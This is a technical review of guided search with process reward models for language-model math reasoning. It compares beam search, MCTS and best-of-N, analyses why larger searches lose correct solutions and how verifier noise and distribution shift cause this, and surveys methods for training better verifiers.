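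Other positive results support narrower claims. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), widening PRM-guided beam search from 1 to 4 improved results by 8.9 points for a Mistral solver, 6.2 for Llama and 3.4 for Qwen. Best-of-N also tends to improve with more candidates, so these gains alone don't show that search uses the extra candidates better. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues mathematically that beam search has a fundamental advantage over best-of-N. But its search evaluates prefixes using sampled continuations, and a reward model scores only the complete responses, so the argument doesn't apply directly to a search that prunes by PRM scores.

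Search won most clearly in the studies by Snell and colleagues and by Ugadiarov and colleagues, where the verifier learned to predict how likely the solver it guided was to succeed on problems like those in the test. The PRM that Cinquin and colleagues used was also trained on solutions from the solver it guided, because Zhang and colleagues built the training data with Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models, including 7-billion-parameter ones. An unfamiliar solver therefore probably doesn't explain the failure. But the filter on that data had removed the solutions where correctness and future success did not match, and 21 of the 23 benchmarks were unfamiliar to the PRM.

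The solvers also differ in strength. Best-of-8 already scores above 93% on seven of the 23 benchmarks, which leaves little room for search to help. If search helps mainly on hard problems, it should do better on the AIME. Of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, best-of-8 solved 9, beam search with cumulative scores solved 14, and MCTS solved 15. At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on 13 problems, so both searches solved more than best-of-8 could have with perfect selection, though they generated far more text. On two other contest sets, OlympiadBench and AMC 2023, both searches did worse than best-of-8.

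Sixty problems are too few to show reliably whether MCTS or best-of-8 is better. Suppose MCTS solved nine problems that best-of-8 missed, and best-of-8 solved three that MCTS missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 15% of the time.

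## Finding where a larger search loses the correct solutions

A guided search fails on a problem either because the solver never wrote a step that could lead to the answer or because the search discarded such a step. More samples or a stronger solver can fix the first problem, while the second calls for a better verifier or discarding fewer steps. A developer can tell which happened by replaying failed searches on problems with known answers.

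### Replaying a failed search

The replay needs a record of every candidate the search scored, including those it dropped. It then goes through the search from the first step:

1. The solver completes each candidate several times. A candidate counts as viable if any of these rollouts reaches the known answer.
2. If no candidate is viable, the failure belongs to generation, and the replay stops.
3. If some candidates are viable but the search kept none of them, the failure belongs to selection, and the replay stops.
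4. Otherwise the replay moves on to the next step.

The count stops at the first failure because, after a selection failure, every later candidate extends a partial solution that cannot lead to a correct one. Counting later failures would attribute the verifier's mistake to the solver.

Yu and colleagues used this kind of attribution on searches that scored 64 candidates at each step and kept eight. For competition problems, they ran 16 rollouts per candidate, or 1,024 per step, so the method is more practical for a sample of failures than for a whole benchmark.

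Those many rollouts also bias the replay towards recording selection failures. If each rollout from any of the 64 candidates has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the answer, all 128 rollouts from the eight kept prefixes fail 88% of the time, while at least one of the 896 rollouts from the 56 discarded prefixes succeeds 59% of the time. Both happen at 52% of such steps, and the replay then records a selection failure even though all the candidates were equally good.

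As a control, the developer can pick eight of the 64 candidates at random and count how often that choice fails under the same labels. If only one candidate is viable, a random choice misses it 87.5% of the time, and if 16 are viable, it misses them all about 8.5% of the time. The failures count against the verifier only to the extent that it does no better than random choice. To check the labels, the developer can also run new rollouts from the candidates labeled viable, since a lucky success will rarely repeat.

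### Coverage as the search grows

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the base models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as solvers and guided each with two kinds of verifier. One was a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd rollout labels. The other was an outcome value model, which scores a partial solution by estimating the solver's probability of success. It was trained on 50 or 100 solutions per problem, labelled only by their final answers.

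The table gives the coverage of a beam search minus that of the same number of independent samples, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on the 500 MATH test problems. The search finished 1 to 32 solutions, and the solver generated eight continuations of each surviving prefix.

| MATH level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
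| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Search led independent sampling at every difficulty level with one finished solution, but trailed it at all of them with 32. With the PRM on Level 4, a lead of 13.5 points became a deficit of 43.8. The losses on GSM8K were smaller, at about 5 points with the PRM and 10 with the value model. The PRM's deficit was smaller on Level 5 than on Level 4, probably because independent sampling found correct solutions to fewer Level 5 problems, which limited how far search could fall behind.

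These comparisons do not use equal computation. A search that keeps 32 prefixes and generates eight continuations of each produces about as much text as 256 independent solutions. It did worse than 32 samples despite using roughly eight times the computation, and the gap would presumably have been larger against 256. The search's early lead is also unequal, because a search that returned one solution had generated eight solutions' worth of text. Comparing it with best-of-8 using the same verifier would be fair, and might have erased the lead.

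Coverage also differs from accuracy when a user can't check answers and must pick one. A search whose 32 solutions mostly agree on the right answer can then beat 32 samples that contain it once. The losses in the table translate directly into unsolved problems only where a reliable method, such as a proof checker, can check the finished work.

When Yu and colleagues replayed the failures of searches guided by the value model, selection accounted for most of them:

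| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.5% | 77.1% |

Yu and colleagues didn't replay the searches guided by the PRM. They expected similar generation failures there because they considered generation and selection independent stages, but the two are not fully independent, since the solver can only extend the prefixes that the verifier kept. Still, the PRM lost more coverage than the value model, so its selection failures are probably at least as common. Its weakness may come partly from its training data, which they describe as noisy and missing some labels. They also fine-tuned the solvers for the two verifiers on different solutions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of using a PRM instead of a value model.

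A further experiment tested only the first step, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one viable first step to choose from, but the share of problems for which the verifier kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. In complete searches that kept eight prefixes, generating more candidates also did not raise coverage and sometimes lowered it.

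Larger searches don't always do worse. In *Value-Guided Search*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million long reasoning traces and used it to guide DeepSeek reasoning models. Their search chose among blocks of text and ended with a weighted vote. It gained more from additional computation than standard methods such as majority voting did. Yu and colleagues did not vary the size of their verifiers or the amount of training data, and they acknowledge that increasing either might reduce the failures.

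### Whether unfamiliar problems make it worse

Yu and colleagues also conclude that the losses grow on problems unlike the training data. To test this, they retrained everything without the Level 4 problems and tested on Level 4, then did the same for Level 5. These are the coverage differences at 32 solutions:

| | Level 4, included in training | Level 4, held out | Level 5, included in training | Level 5, held out |
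|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | −19.3 | −25.8 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM | −43.8 | −46.1 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The value model's extra loss is clear, at 6.5 points on Level 4 and 8.9 on Level 5. The PRM's is 2.3 and 1.3 points, or about three of the 128 Level 4 problems and two of the 134 Level 5 problems in the test set. With one finished solution, the PRM's lead on Level 5 grew from 2.5 to 5.0 points when that level was held out.

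The claim holds for the value model but remains unproven for the PRM. Perhaps the PRM already ranked Level 4 and 5 prefixes so poorly that leaving those levels out of training could do little further harm. The design also makes the cause hard to identify, because the solver and the verifier were both trained without the held-out levels. A solver trained without Level 5 problems writes different steps and has a different sampling baseline. Problems from a held-out MATH level are also only mildly unfamiliar, since they come from the same contests as the rest.

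### Bad rankings or shared beginnings

A beam search can lose coverage through misranking, but also because its finished solutions share early steps. A set of 32 solutions may therefore amount to far fewer independent attempts.

Finished solutions would share some first steps even if the scores were random. Suppose a search generates eight continuations for each of 32 prefixes at every step and keeps 32 of the 256 at random. About a third of the prefixes have no surviving continuation each time, so after ten steps the 32 finished solutions descend from only six or seven different first steps. If one first step in ten is viable, 32 independent attempts have a 97% chance of including a viable one, but six or seven have only about a 50% chance. The chance of including a viable first step can therefore fall by more than 40 percentage points even if the verifier does not favour bad steps.

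Useful scores may speed up the narrowing, because continuations of a highly rated prefix tend to be rated highly together. This can lose correct solutions even when the ranking is reasonable. Suppose there are two approaches to a type of problem, one of which works 60% of the time and the other 50%, independently. If a PRM can't predict which will work on a given problem, 0.6 and 0.5 are the correct scores. If the beam fills up with the 0.6 approach, coverage is at most 60%, whereas keeping both approaches would allow up to 80%. The replay would record a selection failure whenever only the abandoned approach worked, although no better ranking was possible from the information available to the PRM.

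Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024) has the most direct evidence that sharing one search budget among all candidates matters. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama solver on MATH problems, beam search with 4 candidates matched best-of-16, and with 16 candidates it matched best-of-256. But on easier problems with large budgets, beam search did worse than best-of-N and sometimes worse than majority voting. The team inspected the search trees and found that all the surviving candidates could descend from a single highly scored step. They then split the budget among separate subtrees, each of which followed its own best-scoring step. With the same PRM, this did better than beam search at large budgets and worse at small ones.

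Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, found a similar pattern in particle filtering, a search that draws the surviving prefixes at random, with higher chances for higher scores. They tracked the effective sample size, which is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the chance of drawing prefix $i$. Four prefixes with equal chances give an effective size of 4. If one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, it is about 1.06. On the 2025 AIME, runs with a larger effective size were more accurate. This is suggestive only, because on an easy problem all the prefixes may be good and score alike, which raises both the effective size and the accuracy.

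Misranking also contributes. At the first step, the candidates share nothing except the problem, yet Yu and colleagues still found a large gap between what their verifiers kept and what a perfect verifier would have kept, even when the search kept 16 candidates.

Nobody has measured how much each of the two causes contributes to the 43.8 points, but a simple experiment could. It would replace the single beam of 32 prefixes with 32 separate greedy searches of eight candidates each, which generate the same amount of text but cannot displace one another's prefixes. The coverage gained over the single beam would measure the loss from competition between prefixes, and any remaining shortfall against 32 independent samples would measure the loss from the PRM leading separate searches into the same mistakes.

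### What taking the maximum does to noisy scores

Misranking is partly statistical, and this part affects any imperfect verifier. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because its score is too high by chance, and usually both contribute. Researchers call this the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the scores and $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality. Let $\kappa_K$ be the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The top candidate's score then overstates its quality by an average of

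$$(1-h^2)\,s\,\kappa_K,$$

assuming normal distributions and no other bias. Take $s = 0.2$ and $h^2 = 0.5$. With 8 candidates $\kappa_K$ is 1.42, so the winner scores 0.28 above the average candidate, and half of that is luck. With 64 candidates $\kappa_K$ is about 2.34, and the winner scores 0.47 above average, again half of it luck. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, but so does the real gain.

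Joo and Klabjan analyze how often the highest-scoring candidate is non-viable. They assume that the PRM's score for a prefix at step $t$ is the sum of its true value, a bounded bias and a random error. They also assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and that neither $\sigma_t$ nor the bound on the bias increases as the solution gets longer. Suppose a greedy search chooses among $N^\star$ viable candidates and $N^-$ non-viable ones. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest amount by which any viable candidate's true value plus bias exceeds that of any non-viable one.

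Their lower bound on the chance of failure comes from choosing a cutoff and asking for two things at once:

- Every viable candidate scores below the cutoff. Put the cutoff at $a$ standard deviations above the best viable candidate's error-free score. Then this happens with probability at least $\Phi(a)^{N^\star}$, where $\Phi(a)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $a$.
- At least one non-viable candidate scores above the cutoff. None is more than $\Gamma$ behind the best viable candidate, so an error larger than $a + \Gamma/\sigma_t$ standard deviations is enough. The chance that at least one of them has such an error is at least $1-\Phi(a+\Gamma/\sigma_t)^{N^-}$.

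The errors are independent, so the two probabilities multiply:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \;\ge\; \Phi(a)^{N^\star}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(a+\frac{\Gamma}{\sigma_t}\right)^{N^-}\right].$$

This holds for every $a$, so the best bound comes from the $a$ that maximizes the right side. With two viable candidates, six rivals and a lead of one standard deviation, the best $a$ is about 0.25, which gives a bound of $0.358 \times 0.488$, or 17.5%. With 14 rivals, the best bound is 29.8%.

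The true risk is higher, since a search can also fail in ways that don't fit any one cutoff. If all the viable candidates have the same true value, and all the rivals trail by one standard deviation, the exact figures come from numerical integration:

| Viable candidates | Non-viable candidates | Lower bound on failure | Exact failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 17.5% | 39% |
| 2 | 14 | 29.8% | 56% |
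| 4 | 12 | 13.9% | 33% |
| 16 | 48 | 8.6% | 22% |

The second row has more nonviable candidates than the first but no more viable ones, as happens on a harder problem or with a weaker solver. This is a problem because search was supposed to help most where the solver is weak.

In the first, third and fourth rows, the same solver writes between 8 and 64 candidates, a quarter of them viable, and failure becomes less common as the pool grows. The chance that the solver writes no viable candidate also falls, from 10% with 8 candidates to 1% with 16. Joo and Klabjan point out that the benefit of a larger pool depends on the balance between extra viable candidates and extra rivals. With independent normal errors and a real lead, the balance favours the larger pool.

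That is hard to reconcile with the first-step experiment, in which the verifiers were sometimes less likely to keep a viable candidate when there were more to choose from. This can happen only if the very highest scores are less reliable than the scores just below them, which independent noise of this kind cannot produce. Some bad steps must receive top scores for a systematic reason, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such a step.

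*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* proposes a limit on the useful number of candidates, based on the same idea of noisy scores. If correct candidates lead by $\Delta$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit is

$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 2.6 for a lead of one standard deviation and 8.4 for a lead of two. The derivation assumes exactly one correct candidate however large the pool. It also marks roughly the point where the best wrong candidate catches up with the correct one, which is not the point where search becomes worse than drawing a single solution. With 16 candidates and a lead of one standard deviation, far beyond the limit, the top score still belongs to the correct candidate 26% of the time. A random choice would find it 6% of the time.

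In the accompanying experiments, wider searches lowered accuracy only when they were guided by the solver's own confidence in its text. With that guide, widening the beam from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for a Llama solver and 3.9 for a Mistral one, with standard errors of about 3 points at the wider setting. Accuracy hardly changed for another Qwen solver. More practically, the paper suggests checking the margin between the top two candidates. In one set of biology questions, 44% of selections had a margin below 0.1 on the confidence scale, and the paper interprets such choices as close to coin tosses.

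### How width and depth change the risk

Joo and Klabjan extend their bound to a beam of width $w$ by replacing the chance of at least one large error among the non-viable candidates with the chance of at least $w$. For two viable candidates and 14 rivals, with a lead of one standard deviation, the results are:

| Beam width | Lower bound on failure at one step | Upper bound on surviving five steps |
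|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.8% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 39% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 71% |

The last column assumes that the mix of candidates is the same at each step. For the greedy search, the value is $0.702^5$, or 0.17. With the exact failure rate of 56% instead, only about 2% of greedy searches would survive.

A wider beam protects less well against systematic errors than against random ones. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* gives the relevant count in a related setting. If $k-1$ rivals can outrank the best prefix without random error, a beam of width $b$ loses that prefix once $b-k+1$ others overtake it by error. Two rivals that the PRM always overrates would thus reduce the effective width of a beam of four to two, and raise the bound in the table from 6.7% to about 15%.

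According to the abstract of Joo and Klabjan's paper, non-viable prefixes become more likely to receive spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper. Their theorems don't require this, and instead assume that the noise never grows with depth. The accumulated risk still grows with each step. Suppose the noise shrinks so that the lead is 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 standard deviations at five successive steps. The chance that greedy search fails at each step is then at least 30%, 16%, 7%, 3% and 1%, so at most 53% of searches survive all five. Most of the risk comes from the first two choices, so a search with spare computation should probably use it there.

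Joo and Klabjan also added noise to a PRM's scores, on 100 MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen solver and a Skywork PRM of the same size. They give the accuracy of ordinary beam search without added noise as 76% in one place and 71% in another, and only 71% fits their percentage changes. Accuracy rose from 71% to 73% with noise of standard deviation 0.1, though with only 100 problems this could easily be chance. Larger amounts of noise lowered accuracy, as the theory requires, to 62% with a standard deviation of 1 and 59% with 3. If the scores run from 0 to 1, as PRM scores usually do, a standard deviation of 3 leaves very little of the original ranking. The 12-point drop then gives a rough idea of how much the PRM had contributed to this search.

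Errors can also build up without any single fatal choice. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study a verifier whose scores arrive one step late, so each prefix gets the score its parent should have received. All continuations of the same prefix then tie, and the search has no basis for choosing among them. A bad step shows up in the score only after a greedy search has committed to it. The same delay made the beam search fail in the car problem, and the *Hard2Verify* results suggest that it is common in practice.

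### Prefixes that a test set doesn't contain

The systematic errors that ruin large searches may be nearly invisible in an ordinary test. Suppose that 20% of a solver's candidate steps are sound and get scores a little above 0.9. Another 1% contain an error the PRM can't see and get 0.99, and the rest get low scores. On a test set of ordinary solutions, 95% of the steps scoring above 0.9 are sound, which looks excellent. A search that takes the highest score picks a flawed step whenever there is one:

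| Candidates per step | Chance that the top-scoring step is flawed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

The PRM, the solver and the problem are the same in every row. Only the amount of searching changes, and with it the kind of prefix that the PRM has to score. Search therefore produces a third kind of shift, in addition to those from new problems and new solvers. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same effect in decision-making generally, where optimising against a model can exploit its errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

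The effect compounds as the search proceeds. By the fifth step, every remaining prefix has survived four rounds of selection. Obvious mistakes are mostly gone, and the dead ends that remain are the ones the PRM scores highly. Its training data contained few such prefixes unless the developers deliberately collected them.

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) documents this kind of shift in constraint puzzles, where a program can determine whether a partial solution is a dead end. A small learned verifier was trained mostly on easy dead ends near the start of a search, but the search then ran into hard ones close to the critical decisions. More than ten times as much training data of the same sort did not make the verifier precise enough. Training on dead ends from the search itself addressed the mismatch, but the verifier drifted from round to round, and the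 search soon solved almost nothing. The same search solved every puzzle with a perfect checker, so the search procedure was sound. Whether mathematical text behaves the same way is an open question, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject.

There is evidence that PRMs overrate unfinished solutions in mathematics. Giannone and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores for 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH problems with success rates estimated by sampling. The scores were consistently higher than the success rates. Some of the excess may arise only because the Qwen team trained this PRM largely to recognise correct steps rather than to estimate the probability of success.

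To measure the shift directly, a developer can save the prefixes that a search kept, along with random prefixes of the same length from the same solver on the same problems. The developer can then run new rollouts from both groups and compare their success rates with the PRM's scores. Suppose the random prefixes average a score of 0.60 and succeed 58% of the time, while the kept ones average 0.90 and succeed 65% of the time. The PRM then looks accurate on ordinary prefixes but is far too optimistic about the ones the search selects. The developer should run this test with the width and number of candidates planned for the real search, because a PRM that is accurate with 8 candidates per step may not be accurate with 64.

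## Training a better verifier

Most of the guided searches that did worse than best-of-N relied on small PRMs, trained largely on school and competition problems, so the failures may be due to these PRMs rather than to guided search itself. Guided search can work in principle because the success probability of a prefix is the average over its possible next steps, weighted by how often the solver writes each one. At least one next step must therefore have a success probability as high as the prefix's. For example, if a prefix succeeds 30% of the time and the solver is equally likely to write either of two next steps, a 10% chance of success after one means a 50% chance after the other. A greedy search that compared every possible next step using exact success probabilities would never lower its chance of success, and it would reach a correct answer whenever the solver had any chance of one.

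Even with exact expected rewards as scores, a beam search can end with a suboptimal result, as Rohatgi and colleagues show with a tree of $H$ steps. By the halfway point, the search has rejected every prefix that begins with one particular step, at any beam width up to $2^{H/2-1}$, which is 512 for twenty steps. A search that needs only one right answer avoids this failure, for the reason just given. Better scores should help such a search, and researchers have tried several ways of getting them.

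### Showing the verifier similar problems

Zhu and colleagues try to make new problems less unfamiliar. Before their PRM judges a step, it reads similar problems whose solutions already carry marks for right and wrong steps. The retrieval has two stages:

1. An embedding model turns the new problem and each stored problem into a vector. The closest stored problems go at the start of the prompt, with their marked solutions.
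2. The solutions to a somewhat larger set of similar problems form a pool of steps. The steps most like the one under judgement go just before it in the prompt.

Drawing the steps only from similar problems avoids false matches, such as between a $p$ that stands for a prime in one problem and a $p$ that stands for a probability in another. The similar problems are meant to help with problem shift, and the similar steps are meant to help with solver shift.

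Zhu and colleagues trained the PRM on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and retrieved from PRM800K and the Math-Shepherd data. They also trained versions without one or both kinds of retrieval. These are the F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Retrieved material | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Steps only | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
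| Problems only | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

Retrieving similar problems accounts for most of the gain, except on Omni-MATH, where retrieving similar steps helps more. The total gain is largest on GSM8K and smallest on MATH. The Math-Shepherd data adds GSM8K problems, which PRM800K does not contain, so retrieval seems to supply what the training lacked. This is encouraging, but it also means the method depends on having something relevant to retrieve. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is small and that problems with similar wording can differ mathematically. Adding a third reference problem slightly lowered the score.

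The full version is also stricter than the Qwen team's PRM trained on PRM800K. On Omni-MATH, it locates 53% of errors, compared with 30% for the Qwen PRM, but accepts only 63% of correct solutions, compared with 86%. The added strictness wouldn't harm a search if it lowered all scores equally, but F1 doesn't measure whether it did. Nobody has reported using the full version in a search. It could cause problems there because it scores each step as if all earlier steps were correct, and a search often extends prefixes that already contain an error.

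### Verifiers that write out their checks

Most PRMs read a step and immediately output a number. A generative verifier first writes a check of the step, then a verdict, and the probability it assigns to the verdict "correct" can serve as the score.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a verifier, ThinkPRM, from very few labels. They prompted an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to check solutions from PRM800K, and kept a check only if it was reasonably short and agreed with the human labels at every step. They then fine-tuned reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 of these checks, which covered about 8,000 step labels. Without this training, reasoning models checked solutions unreliably. Changing a few words of the instruction could move F1 by 3 to 4 points, and in many checks the models got stuck in loops or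 solved the problem again without giving a verdict.

The filter mattered too. When Khalifa and colleagues kept every check that was right about the solution as a whole, they had 128,000 checks instead of 65,000, but the verifier trained on them was clearly worse at guiding beam search.

Khalifa and colleagues tested ThinkPRM in search on 100 MATH problems, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the solver. The 1.5-billion-parameter version beat a conventional PRM by about 5 points, although that PRM had the same base model and was trained on all 712,000 labels in its training set. Averaging four independent checks of each prefix added another 5 points or more. A 5-point difference is small on 100 problems. If the solver got twelve problems right only with ThinkPRM and seven only with the conventional PRM, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 36% of the time. Because search was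 slow, they ran best-of-N with a different solver, so their results don't show whether guided search beat best-of-N.

The evidence for ThinkPRM on unfamiliar subjects comes from ranking finished solutions. After training only on mathematics, ThinkPRM beat the conventional PRM by 8 points on 86 graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on 200 programming tasks. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B performed poorly on the programming tasks, although Chen and colleagues had found that mathematics PRMs help to rank programs.

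Written checks take a lot of compute. ThinkPRM's usually ran to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, and each one processes the whole prefix again. The beam search in the earlier estimate needs 240 checks. At 1,000 tokens each, they add 240,000 tokens to the 48,000 that the search processed with an ordinary PRM of the same size. The total would be enough for a vote among 288 solutions, or for best-of-96 with the same written checks.

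Khalifa and colleagues note that scores from generative verifiers cluster near 0 and 1. These scores are good enough for accepting or rejecting a step, but a search that must choose among six candidates all scoring about 0.99 is choosing almost at random. The researchers also found that once the verifier labels one step wrong, it is more likely to label the following steps wrong.

### A verifier that reads ahead

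*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares several later verifiers of this kind. The F1 of R-PRM, a generative verifier from 2025, is 17 points lower on Omni-MATH than on MATH, a drop almost as large as that of the Qwen team's PRM trained on PRM800K. But the F1 of GenPRM, another generative verifier from 2025, drops only 4 points and averages 74.3. So writing out a check can greatly reduce how much error-finding worsens on harder and less familiar problems, but it doesn't always.

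To judge a step, the paper's own verifier, GPRM, also uses the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. A large teacher model inserted errors into solutions and wrote analyses of them for GPRM to imitate. GPRM was then trained with reinforcement learning on hard cases from PRM800K.

In a search the later steps don't exist yet, so the solver has to complete every candidate before GPRM can score it. This replaces the hard task of scoring an unfinished solution with the easier one of scoring a finished solution, much as lookahead search does. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the solver and eight candidates per step, the results on six benchmarks were:

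| 4-billion-parameter GPRM | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, reading ahead | 50.0% | 163,000 |
| Greedy search, reading ahead | 55.0% | 262,000 |
| Best-of-8, not reading ahead | 47.8% | 140,000 |
| Greedy search, not reading ahead | 48.6% | 152,000 |

Greedy search's 5-point advantage over best-of-8 is among the largest reported for guided search, but the search used 1.6 times as many tokens, so best-of-13 would be a fairer comparison. The advantage also depends heavily on AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems on which the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 63% to 85%. With the 14-billion-parameter model, search had a 4-point advantage overall, but average accuracy on the other five sets was 48.6% with search and 48.4% with best-of-8.

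GPRM's F1 of 74.3 on ProcessBench should be read with the same caution. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues removed the later steps of the solutions, the F1 of a version that had not yet had reinforcement learning fell from 72.3 to 56.3. A search that scores partial solutions has no later steps to give the verifier, so the verifier would perform more like the weaker version.

### Labels from formal tools

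Another way to improve a verifier is to train it on better labels. Kamoi and colleagues (2025) took step labels from Z3, a program that checks logical constraints, and Isabelle, a proof assistant. These labels avoid the noise of rollouts, but a faulty translation into formal language can still make a label wrong. According to *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026), the resulting PRMs also improved on ordinary mathematics and general reasoning, which the tools can't check directly. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) derives precise step labels from planning problems. The evaluations described for both approaches cover error-finding or the ranking of finished solutions, not guided search.

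Rahman and Alsharari try to explain the transfer with a bound on the PRM's error on new tasks:

$$R_{\text{new}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + \Delta + D(1+2L) + \text{terms that shrink with more data}.$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on the training labels, $\Delta$ is the share of labels that the formal tool gets wrong, and $L$ measures how sharply the PRM's output can change between similar steps. $D$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of training steps and new steps, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of steps. The bound assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution.

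More data can't reduce the term with $D$, and that term makes the bound nearly useless here. Steps of formal logic are easy to tell apart from steps of school algebra, so $D$ between them is close to 1, and a bound of 1 or more has no use, since an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. The published values also don't follow the formula. One table gives a bound of 0.252 for $D = 0.30$, but the bound should be at least 0.30 because no other term is negative.

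For steps that a search has chosen, $D$ would have to measure the distance to the steps the search keeps, and those change with the PRM and the number of candidates. A cruder but more informative calculation starts from the share $\varepsilon$ of the solver's ordinary steps that the PRM badly misjudges. The best-scoring of $K$ candidates is a misjudged step at most $K\varepsilon$ of the time, or 64% when $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $K$ is 64.

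Rahman and Alsharari also bound the error of best-of-$K$:

$$(1-p)^K + K\varepsilon(1-p)^{K-1} + \binom{K}{2}\varepsilon^2,$$

where $p$ is the chance that a solution is right and $\varepsilon$ is now the PRM's error rate per step. This can't be correct in general. Suppose half of all ten-step solutions are wrong, each because of a single bad step, and the PRM approves everything. It is then wrong about 5% of steps, and the formula limits the error of best-of-2 to about 30%. But the PRM has no basis for choosing between the two solutions, so the true error is 50%.

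### Training on what the search produces

None of these methods directly addresses the shift that search causes. The obvious remedy is to train the PRM on the prefixes that search selects. A developer runs the search, saves both the kept and the dropped prefixes, labels them with new rollouts, retrains the PRM and repeats. In the earlier example of overrated steps, selection among 64 candidates raised the share of flawed steps from 1% to 47%. The same number of labels on selected steps would therefore include nearly fifty times as many examples of the mistake that needs correcting.

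This procedure needs problems with known answers, because a rollout counts as a success only if its result can be confirmed. Majority voting is a poor substitute for known answers. In the car problem, the majority answer was 45 km/h, so labels based on the vote would have marked the two wrong solutions as good and the right one as bad. The verifier therefore has to learn its corrections from solved problems, and they may not carry over to new ones. Repeating the loop also risks the drift that ruined the verifier in the constraint puzzles.

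ReST-MCTS\*, a method from 2024, puts process rewards into a Monte Carlo tree search and trains on the solutions that the search produces, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* describes it. Ma and colleagues tested a related idea without the loop. They built training data with a tree search that explores broadly at first and then favours branches whose rollouts reach the known answer. They then used the new PRM with four solvers. The table gives the average accuracy on the AIME, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH:

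| Solver | Beam search, PRM trained on PRM800K | Beam search, new PRM | Best-of-N, new PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.3% | 24.7% | 23.4% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 26.8% | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 20.9% | 21.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 30.1% | 32.2% | 31.7% |

The new PRM guided beam search better with every solver. Its training problems included MATH-500, one of the four test sets, but it still led by 1.5 to 2.6 points on the other three. Beam search with the new PRM beat best-of-N by about a point for three of the solvers, and by less for GLM-4-9B.

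This only partly tests retraining. Known answers guided the tree search that produced the data, so the search did not tend to collect the steps that a PRM overrates.

### Scores that can recover after an error

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* changes what the PRM predicts. Its model, RSP, tracks the probability $p_t$ that the solution contains no unresolved error after step $t$. For each step it predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step spoils a valid solution, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes a spoiled one. Then

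$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1.$$

Suppose the solver first gives 45 km/h and then corrects itself. If the first line has a break probability of 0.9, the score falls to 0.10. If the next line has a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05, the score rises to about 0.82. A search that prunes after the first line would still lose the solution, but one that keeps it until the correction would then stop penalising it.

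The formula also lets RSP learn from two kinds of label. Human labels from a fifth of PRM800K set the targets for individual steps. Three times as many solutions have only a label for the final result, which sets the target for the last $p_t$. Since that value depends on every earlier break and repair, training on it also adjusts the earlier predictions.

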